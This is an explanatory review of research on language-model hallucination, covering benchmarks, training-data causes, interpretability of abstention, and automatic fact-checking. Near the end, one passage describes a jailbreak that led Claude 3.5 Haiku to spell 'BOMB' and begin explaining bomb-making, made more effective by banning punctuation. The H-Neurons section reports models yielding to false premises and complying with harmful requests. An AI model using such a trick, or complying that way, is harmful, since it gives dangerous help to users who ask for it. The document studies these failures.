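If subsequences acted independently, their effects would add up. Suppose "singer … El" contributes 3.0 to Elton John, "New York … El" contributes 1.5 to Elvis Crespo, and the two names are otherwise equally common. Elton John would be e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as Crespo. Another 1.0 from "Lion King" would raise this to about 12 times. In practice, subsequences overlap, and Sun and colleagues offer this part of their account as an intuition rather than a rigorous proof.

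The account explains why some errors are confident and others are not. When a wrong association is far stronger than the right one, the model gives the same false answer nearly every time. When both are weak, as with a rare fact, its choice is close to random. Sun and colleagues show, for a simplified model of training, that the size of each correction depends on how often a subsequence occurs. Training therefore fits common patterns well and may hardly adjust rare ones.

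Their tracing algorithm looks for the part of a prompt that brings on a particular error:

1. It makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. "Born", for example, may become "died" or "founded".
2. It runs the model on the variants and records which outputs contain the original error.
3. It scores each token of the original prompt by how much more often the error appears when that token is present.
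4. It keeps the 20 best candidates, adds one more token to each, scores them again and repeats.

To test the result, Sun and colleagues surrounded the subsequence with random tokens or text from another language model and counted how often the error recurred. They used seven sets of prompts whose errors a program could verify. When the subsequence was half as long as the prompt, the error recurred 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% in Olmo-7B. The best of the older methods for scoring the importance of words reached 19.8% and 27.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it searches for the property that the test measures and the older methods do not.

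In one case, GPT-4o had to summarise a paper from a link that contained only the site's address and a number. It instead described the much more famous paper that introduced the Adam optimiser. The algorithm traced the error to fragments of the link. When Sun and colleagues placed similar links after gibberish, or after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o again named the Adam paper. This is causal evidence about the prompt, because the researchers changed the input and observed the output.

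The evidence that these errors come from the training data is weaker. Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could count how many of the roughly 400 million documents that contained a trigger also contained the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. But that leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and documents could be up to 4,096 tokens long, so the trigger and the false output might be pages apart. Nobody retrained Olmo without those documents to see whether the errors went away.

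### Errors about facts the model knows

None of this establishes that a model had the right fact available when it made the error. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark, TrapQA, to test this. Its larger part consists of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives two names, a description that fits both people and a fact that rules out one of them. In a simplified example, the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the question describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the phrase "special relativity" is a strong cue for Einstein.

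Hu and colleagues ran four models without web search, each at two levels of reasoning effort. They also asked two questions, or probes, about the decisive fact, one for each scientist. If a model answers both correctly, the fact is accessible in Kim and colleagues' sense, barring lucky guesses. In a control condition, they put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt.

| Model and reasoning setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Questions with both probes right | Errors made despite both probes right |
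|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 76.3% | 60.7% of errors |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 86.3% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 59.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6% | 0% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 97.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 0% | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 85.5% | 57.6% |
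| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 87.0% | 53.0% |

Error rates with names only ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors were misapplied-knowledge errors, in which the model had answered both probes correctly but still got the question wrong. Gemini's high shares of these errors are less informative than they look, because it answered both probes correctly on nearly every question and so had few chances to make any other kind of error. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate.

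Hu and colleagues add that complete ignorance, with both probes wrong, accounts for at most 5.5% of errors in any setting. Missing knowledge could explain more errors than that, because a model can lack relevant knowledge and still get one probe right. For example, a model that wrongly credits Fermi as well with formulating special relativity gets one probe right and one wrong, and then has no good basis for choosing between the two men. Missing knowledge could explain up to 64% of Claude's errors at high effort and 39% at low effort if we count every error with at least one wrong probe.

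Models usually made considerably fewer errors when they had the relevant facts. Claude at high effort was wrong on 2.6% of the questions where it had both facts and on 28.9% of the others. Having the facts made little difference for DeepSeek with reasoning off, which was wrong on 34.5% and 41.3% respectively. Turning reasoning on cut DeepSeek's overall error rate by more than two-thirds, plausibly because writing out its reasoning lets a model recall the decisive fact before picking a name. However, reasoning barely helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini.

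The data do not support fame as the misleading association. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, and error rates in all eight settings were lower on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading links are more specific, such as between a person and an award or a university. They did not measure those links in the training text, which is not public for these models.

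The other 500 questions concern everyday choices, much like the puzzle of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. In one question, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and one model's answer was to walk over without the trailer. DeepSeek was wrong on 182 questions, Claude on 81, GPT on 44 and Gemini on 18. Strictly, these are planning errors rather than hallucinations, but they show the same pattern even though the prompt contains everything needed for the right choice.

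Both sets of questions were designed to trigger such errors, so the error rates don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

### When a frequent association beats the clue

Hu and colleagues accompany the benchmark with a theorem about frequency. In their model, a prompt activates two paths, a shortcut that leads to the wrong answer and another path that leads to the right one. Each path has a prior weight, π, equal to how often it occurs in the training text. The theorem states that, approximately,

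P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ [π(shortcut) / π(right path)] × [confidence of shortcut / confidence of right path]

Confidence here is the probability that a path produces its own answer once the model takes it. Hu and colleagues assume that the shortcut is at least as confident as the right path. If the shortcut is also more frequent in training, both ratios favour the wrong answer, and the model will give it a higher probability than the right one.

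Suppose that training favours Einstein over Fermi by 9 to 1. The clue "did not formulate special relativity" should count for Fermi. By Bayes' rule, the odds on Einstein after reading the clue are the prior odds divided by the weight of the clue. If the clue counts 20 to 1 for Fermi, the odds on Einstein fall to 9 to 20, and Fermi is the more likely answer, with a probability of 69%. If the clue counts only 2 to 1, the odds fall to 9 to 2, and Einstein is still the more likely answer, with a probability of 82%.

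The theorem assumes that the prompt, after introducing both candidates, does not change their relative weight, so the clue counts 1 to 1. The 9 to 1 favourite then keeps its prior probability of 90%. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the clue, but does not prove that any model ignores it. A second theorem, which gives a lower bound on how far the model's probabilities must be from the correct ones, assumes the same failure, so it does not prove it either.

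Hu and colleagues defend the premise for candidates that rarely appear together in training, because the model has had no chance to learn how to choose between them. They also sketch a more general version in which the clue may count, but only up to some limit. If no clue could shift the odds by more than 20 to 1, a prior of 30 to 1 would always outweigh the clue. This version is more realistic, but its prediction depends on a limit that nobody has measured. They state that their experiments are behavioural and do not identify frequency as the only cause of any error.

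In a follow-up, *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) put the clue back into the formula and tested the effect of frequency directly. They invented 50 pairs of people, gave each pair four shared facts and one that told them apart, and trained three open models further on this material. Across runs, they varied how much more often one shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. The larger the imbalance, the more that fact shifted the model's preference towards the person it had appeared with more often. From no imbalance to the largest, this shift (in log-probability per token) rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

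Because Tong and colleagues controlled the training text, their result is much stronger evidence that frequency matters than a correlation with existing documents would be. However, they measured preferences rather than errors, and a shift as small as Llama's may change few answers. Their other experiments suggest that strong associations are also normal when the model is right. Blanking out a single keyword, such as the name of an award, moved the model's preference by about as much on average when its answer was right (0.500) as when it was wrong (0.453). Errors therefore depend on which answer the stronger associations favour, and the strength of any one association does little to predict an error.

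### Associations that override a supplied document

The models McKenna and colleagues tested accepted familiar statements that the premise did not support. Models can do the same with a longer document, producing output that is unfaithful to it. That output may still be true, as when a summary of the mistaken article about the Moon landing names Armstrong.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, studied how this develops during training. They trained small models from scratch on artificial networks in which points represent people and arrows represent relations between them. This let the researchers know every fact the models could have learned.

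In the first experiment, the network had ten points. Each prompt listed some of the network's arrows and asked for a route between two points using only those arrows. Early in training, the models often gave routes that existed in the full network but used arrows missing from the list. For example, if the list contained John → Kim → Scott, a model might answer John → Scott because it had seen that arrow elsewhere. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse. With plenty of training examples, the models later learned to follow the list, but with only 0.1% of the examples, the problem remained however long they trained.

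This suggests that a model first learns the general facts, then learns to defer to a document if it sees enough cases where the two differ. It is unclear whether large models go through the same stages, since they learn from varied text and are explicitly trained to follow instructions.

The second experiment removed the list, so the models had to rely on stored knowledge of a network with 1,000 points. Accuracy rose to almost 100% and then fell as training continued. It fell only from 100% to 98% in a network divided into 10 communities, but from 97% to 85% in one with 50. The typical error, which Dai and colleagues call path compression, was to leave out intermediate steps. For example, a model that had learned David → John → Kim would go straight from David to Kim. The models mostly skipped points with few connections and landed on points with many.

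One explanation for hallucination is that models learn associations between names that often appear together. Suppose David is linked to John, and John to Kim, but David has no direct link to Kim. If David and Kim repeatedly appear in the same training sequences, the model associates them anyway. If that association becomes stronger than the one between David and John, the model asserts a direct relation between David and Kim that does not exist. A model could make the same error in a biography, changing "she studied under a student of Bohr" to "she studied under Bohr".

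To move closer to real language, Dai and colleagues had Gemini turn the routes into 80-word stories about people, then trained new models on the stories. The models again preserved the most intermediate steps early in training and fewer later, even though their prediction loss had settled at a low level. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the stored facts are intact.

Further training partly restored accuracy. Reinforcement learning that rewarded valid arrows raised it by up to about 0.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct routes raised it by up to about 0.2 but sometimes made heavily compressed models worse. All of these models trained repeatedly on data from a small, closed world. Large models train on most of their text far fewer times, so path compression is more likely to affect facts that many documents repeat.

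### Falsehoods copied from text

Sometimes the training text itself is wrong, unlike in the cases so far, where it contained the right answer and the model failed to use it. Kalai and colleagues excluded this case by assuming error-free training data, but real data include myths, hoaxes and outdated facts, and a model that has learned its text well will repeat some of them. The standard demonstration is TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark that Tong and colleagues cite as showing that models can reproduce common human falsehoods.

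Chatbots that search the web can also pick up a falsehood after training, from a page they have just retrieved, and give an answer that is faithful to the page but false. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (September 2025) reported a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims had doubled in a year. Over that year, developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made chatbots more useful but also exposed them to more false claims. The figures do not separate the two effects, and a chatbot that declines fewer questions will make more errors even if its sources are no worse.

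More recent results are mixed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims from the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test of 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, including a story that blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic monastery. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". The two tests used different claims and different sets of chatbots, so their results do not establish a trend.

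The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors over five months in which it asked chatbots about false claims and fake content online. It did not give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Most of the errors involved misjudging images and videos rather than copying statements. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. One case fits the copying pattern well, because the chatbot cited fake news articles as evidence. Some errors persisted after Full Fact published its findings. Both Gemini versions still called the Artemis picture real, so a chatbot does not necessarily use a correction that is available online.

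### Tracing an output to its source

If a model has copied a falsehood from its training data, it should be possible to find the source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of the open OLMo models, which is 3.2 billion documents for the largest model. For each response, the tool finds the longest stretches of text that appear word for word in the data, keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. The index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the tool can look up a phrase as one would look up a word in a dictionary. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

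The tool is useful for fact-checking. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool showed training documents containing the same words, and a user could often open the original web page and judge its reliability. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the output, or even as evidence for it.

Their warning is justified. A common sentence may occur in thousands of documents, and removing the one on the screen would probably not change the output. The matching words may come from a document on another subject, since "was born on 3 July" appears in the biographies of many people. A model can also produce the same words by coincidence from patterns it learned elsewhere. Showing that a document caused an output requires training the model without it and seeing whether the output changes, or having a reliable estimate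 of what would happen.

The absence of a match proves little either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Errors that arise from associations are even harder to trace this way. A model can claim that Elton John was born in New York even if no document says so, because it can combine links from many documents that are each correct.

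Researchers have tried to estimate causes more directly. *TRAK* (2023) treats fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, and uses a benchmark of facts that a model got right only after extra training. But the benchmark counts a method as successful if it retrieves texts that express the same fact, so it still tests for matching content. Liu, Blanton and colleagues say that influence functions, an older technique that uses training gradients to estimate the effect of single examples, require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

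"Tracing" can also mean finding evidence to check a claim, rather than finding its source in the training data. *HART* (Liang, 2026) presents a system that takes a false passage from a model's output and retrieves evidence about its subject from a collection built from Wikipedia and official websites, without searching the training text. If a model gave a wrong birthday, OLMoTrace might find a training document with the same date, while HART would look for a page with the correct one. HART therefore helps show that a sentence is false and what the truth is, but not where the error came from.

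The method ranked the right evidence first for 80% of false passages from a Qwen model and 75% of those from a Mistral model, compared with about 10% for a standard keyword search. The task was easier than searching the open web, because the 34,943 documents searched were evidence that annotators had already gathered for the passages in the dataset.

HART also assigns each false passage an "error mechanism", such as entity mismatch, reasoning failure or fabrication. A classifier predicts this label from the passage's wording and context, and nobody examined the models that wrote the passages to check the labels. Liang reports 83.3% accuracy, but about 84% of the passages are labeled as fabrication, so a program that always chose that label would do about as well.

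## How a model decides whether to answer

A model that lacks a fact, or whose associations favour the wrong one, could still say "I don't know" if it can distinguish what it has learned from what it has not. Researchers who looked inside models have found a familiarity signal, internal activity that marks a subject as known and makes the model more likely to answer. They disagree about how much of the decision this signal explains.

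### A default to decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers with 30 million artificial units, few of which are active at once. They call these units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, some respond to Michael Jordan, and others to questions that the assistant says it can't answer.

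An attribution graph shows which features led to a particular output token on one prompt, and how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others. Lindsey and colleagues pruned the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The graph describes the substitute network, which imitates Haiku imperfectly and takes Haiku's attention patterns as given. The mechanisms in the graph are therefore only hypotheses about Haiku, and the researchers tested each one by raising or lowering the features in Haiku itself.

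One test used an invented name, Michael Batkin. Haiku completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. In the graph for the start of this apology, features related to sports promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so it seems to be on by default. "Unknown name" features also activate it, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

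Haiku answered "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. The features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. On this account, Haiku declines by default and answers only when something familiar suppresses that default, so it does not need to detect when it lacks the answer.

The interventions mostly supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they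 have found only part of the mechanism.

They also traced a naturally occurring error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when it was asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened these active features enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

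The signal responded to the name, but the question required a particular fact about the person. Once Haiku had started to answer, a well-known paper from Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess. This may be one reason invented references are so common, since a model can recognise many more authors than it can match to paper titles.

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. They did not measure what share of Haiku's hallucinations begin with a misfire like the one for Karpathy. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, states without qualification that declining to answer is Claude's default behaviour, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a few prompts.

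### The familiarity signal in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in open models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states, and the autoencoder reports how active each one is. The search had four steps:

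1. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete facts about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".
2. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.
3. For each direction, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A direction active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7.
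4. They ranked directions by their lowest score across the four types, which ruled out any that worked only for films, say.

The best directions were in the middle layers. The top direction for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a multiple of a direction to its hidden states as it ran. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. Gemma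 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The signal may also affect recall. Steering towards "unknown" made later parts of the model, including those that normally retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it.

These experiments show that the directions can control refusals, but the model might not rely on them in normal use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this on the same Gemma model. Steering again raised abstention, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown subjects, but it pushed the direction's activity far beyond any value it takes on ordinary prompts. When they set the activity at the subject's name to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it beyond the natural range at the same token raised abstention by 12 points.

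In another test, Che and Li asked questions using either a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", or a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the activity of Ferrando and colleagues' known-name direction recovered none. The useful information was therefore in the hidden state at the name, but not in this direction.

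A broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names, did better than the narrow ones. When Che and Li copied its value from unknown names to matched known ones, they reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention in Llama 3.1 8B but only 27% in Gemma. The reverse swap removed just 7% of the difference in Llama and 61% in Gemma. In Llama, this direction is nearly enough to produce abstention, but the model still abstains without it, perhaps because other parts carry the same information. Haiku's features may be open to the same doubt as the narrow directions, since interventions on those features also had to be unusually strong.

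### How later training shapes the decision

Haiku's answer of "Pickleball" shows that a text predictor guesses when it is used without the assistant format. The tendency to decline comes mostly from later training. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same directions changed refusals in the chat model. This suggests that fine-tuning linked refusal to a familiarity signal the base model already had.

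Developers train models to refuse some questions. In its report on Gemma 2, Google says that adding examples of refusals improved the model's factuality scores. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly.

Fine-tuning can also make hallucination worse. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions without access to documents and varied the share of examples that contained facts the model did not already know. The models learned these new facts much more slowly than the examples that agreed with their existing knowledge, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with the number of new facts they learned. Stopping the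 training early should avoid much of this increase, because by then the model has learned mostly the familiar examples.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations for these hallucinations. Kang and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its fine-tuning examples answered them. If those examples were all confident statements, the model learns to be confident when it lacks the fact, whereas if they said "I don't know", it should learn to abstain, which is presumably the purpose of Meta's extra stage. The other explanation is that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more likely even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that an obscure bridge is in Leeds might then place other bridges there too. Such a misleading association can form without any change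 in how the model decides whether to answer.

Training can also teach a model to decline in response to a superficial cue. Kazei put 784 questions to the small model Qwen3-1.7B, including some about events after its training data ended. It declined 147, all about these later events, and nearly all the later questions mention a year. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got 156 of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, an award that went to Rod Steiger. Kazei had written many of the later questions to elicit refusals, so the totals are a poor guide to typical use. Still, the model seems to have responded to the date rather than to a lack of knowledge.

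Kazei then changed the hidden state just before the first word of the answer. This made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening word, without changing the hidden state, worked equally well. The opposite change turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Changing the hidden state in this way therefore controls how a response begins but has little effect on what the model knows.

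### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they measured its contribution while the model wrote the key words of the answer. They trained a classifier on these measurements, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

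In six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier needed 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons. It identified wrong answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% when it used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this reading, the neurons promote answering in general rather than storing particular false facts. But Gao and colleagues concede that simply turning the neurons down is not an effective remedy, because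 it can make a model less helpful.

They also conclude that H-Neurons arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and fine-tuning changed these neurons' weights less than most other neurons' weights. This fits the pickleball example, but the test on base models compared the classifiers only with random guessing. In the chat models, randomly chosen neurons also predicted errors fairly well. The result is therefore better evidence that some signal of error exists before fine-tuning than that these neurons are special.

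Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. As few as two to nine neurons out of 348,160 predicted errors, with an AUROC of up to 0.97 on biomedical questions but only about 0.62 on questions from web searches. The choice of neurons was somewhat arbitrary. In one model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked others that the classifier had left out, and resampling the training data produced noticeably different sets.

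Switching the neurons off in that model lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. The effect was small and in the wrong direction for a hallucination fix. However, Cavus and colleagues scored refusals as incorrect, so part of the drop may have come from the model refusing more often.

The neurons also seem to vary by subject. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers for five models had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on others. Gao and colleagues' classifiers transferred better from trivia to biomedical questions, so it is unclear how much the neurons vary. Still, a single set of neurons responsible for all hallucinations looks unlikely.

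### Defending a wrong answer

Once a model has started to answer, it generates each token from all the text so far, including its own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation with at least one false claim. In a separate test, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

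Suppose a model says that 89 is not a prime number. To name its factors, the model may then write that 89 = 7 × 13, although it would answer 91 if asked to multiply 7 by 13. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The false factors are a misapplied-knowledge error, whatever caused the first mistake. Sun and colleagues argue that snowballing happens because a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with the wrong output, much as the sentence about the Lion King did for Elton John.

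Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricked Haiku into spelling "BOMB" and starting to explain how to make one. The model refused only after finishing its first sentence, and the trick worked somewhat better when the prompt also told it not to use punctuation. Anthropic attributes the delay partly to features that promote grammar and consistency within a sentence. If the same is true of factual errors, a model would be most likely to correct itself at the start of a new sentence. But a model does not always continue the way it began. After most of the refusal openings that Kazei induced, the model went back to answering.

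*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) later tested for snowballing in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It reports the ratio of how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim to how often one follows a supported claim. This ratio rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of this reflects difficult topics, on which a model gets many things wrong for the same reason. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, where the model knew at least something about the topic, the ratio was lower but still rose from 1.08 to 1.71.

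This control is only partial, because a model may know about a scientist's career but not her childhood, and its errors about her childhood would then cluster even if none of them caused the next. Inserting a false claim into otherwise identical answers would be a better test of whether one error causes another. A higher ratio also doesn't mean more errors. If a small model's error rate is 40% after a supported claim and 43% after an unsupported one, while a large model's rates are 20% and 34%, the large model has the higher ratio but is more accurate in both cases.

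### Do other models decline by default?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found almost the reverse of Haiku's default in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the model's highest score for any token that would begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for any token that would begin an abstention. If these scores are 14 and 11, for example, the margin is +3, and a positive margin predicts an answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

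Nguyen and colleagues then measured how each part of the model contributed to the margin. Through roughly the first 80% of the layers, the contributions favoured answering, even when the model eventually abstained. The signals for abstention came late and were often too weak to outweigh them. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Kazei similarly found that wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B had no distinctive feature and looked like the model's default attempt to answer.

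The contrast with Haiku may arise partly because Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definitive answer and passages that lacked the necessary information, whereas the Haiku study used unfamiliar names. Their division of the model into parts that promote answering and parts that promote abstention is also not clear-cut. When they removed the parts labelled as promoting answers, the model switched from abstaining to answering much more often (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%).

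Differences in fine-tuning are another likely explanation. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise people's names. One group of models often declined when the name was unfamiliar, while another group always produced a confident biography. Whether a model declines by default therefore probably depends on how its developer trained it, which would also fit the wide range of hallucination rates among leading models in late 2026.

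Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, derived a steering direction from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether a name was real or fictional. Adding or subtracting it changed how often Qwen3-4B abstained, and the pattern across layers was almost the same whether or not the model reasoned before answering. This similarity matters because most leading models now reason first, although they are far larger than Qwen3-4B. Directions for ambiguous and harmful questions also affected abstention on questions about fictional names, so steering may partly change a general tendency to decline.

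Even when the familiarity signal works, a model that relies on it will decline some questions it could have answered. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study of a Polish model, warns that a system that abstains when familiarity is low will abstain more often on obscure subjects. The Karpathy case is the opposite failure, in which a famous name leads the model to answer when it does not know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated ways of tracking what they know, which could make both failures rarer. Testing this in the leading closed models requires access to their internal states, which only their developers have.

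## Checking the finished text against sources

Anyone who has a finished answer and some reliable evidence can compare the two. Most automatic methods follow a procedure that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, call "Decompose-Then-Verify":

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, ideally with one fact in each.
2. A search program looks for passages about each claim in a collection of documents or on the web.
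3. A language model or a smaller classifier judges whether the passages support the claim.
4. The program reports the supported share, which is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Researchers also call this factual precision.

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, studied in Paris, won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, and died in 1944" contains six claims if we count the place and year of birth separately. Five are true, but Curie died in 1934, so the supported share is 5/6, or 0.83.

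The list of judgements is more useful than the score because it shows that the date of death is the problem. The score also gives every claim equal weight, so medical advice with 19 correct remarks about a drug and one dangerous dose would score 0.95.

The score also depends on how the first step divides the text. If it keeps "born in Warsaw in 1867" as a single claim, the Curie sentence scores 4/5, or 0.80. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. A splitter can extract increasingly vague claims from it, ending with "Michael Collins was a pilot". If four such claims all count, the text gets four points for one fact.

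A claim can lack support because it is false or because the search missed the evidence. The second problem is probably worst for rare facts. If a person's birthday appears only in one obituary and the checker's collection lacks that obituary, stating the birthday correctly would lower the score.

### From FActScore to current methods

FActScore made this procedure popular in 2023 by checking biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) searched Google for evidence instead, so it could check answers on many more subjects. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods that have followed. Developers now routinely use several of them to test chatbots that retrieve documents.

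One of these is RAGAS, a set of tools whose factual-correctness score compares an answer with a reference answer already known to be right. RAGAS splits both texts into claims, then calculates precision (the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports) and recall (the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers). Suppose a reference on Curie contains ten claims and our sentence covers five of them. Its precision is 0.83 and recall is 0.50. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 0.63. Unlike precision, recall penalises an answer that contains very little information.

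A simpler method, known as LLM-as-a-judge, gives a large language model the whole answer and asks for a score. It is flexible, but the score can depend on the prompt's wording. MiniCheck is a cheaper option, a classifier with 770 million parameters that its developers trained on artificial factual errors. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, it matches GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at about a four-hundredth of the cost.

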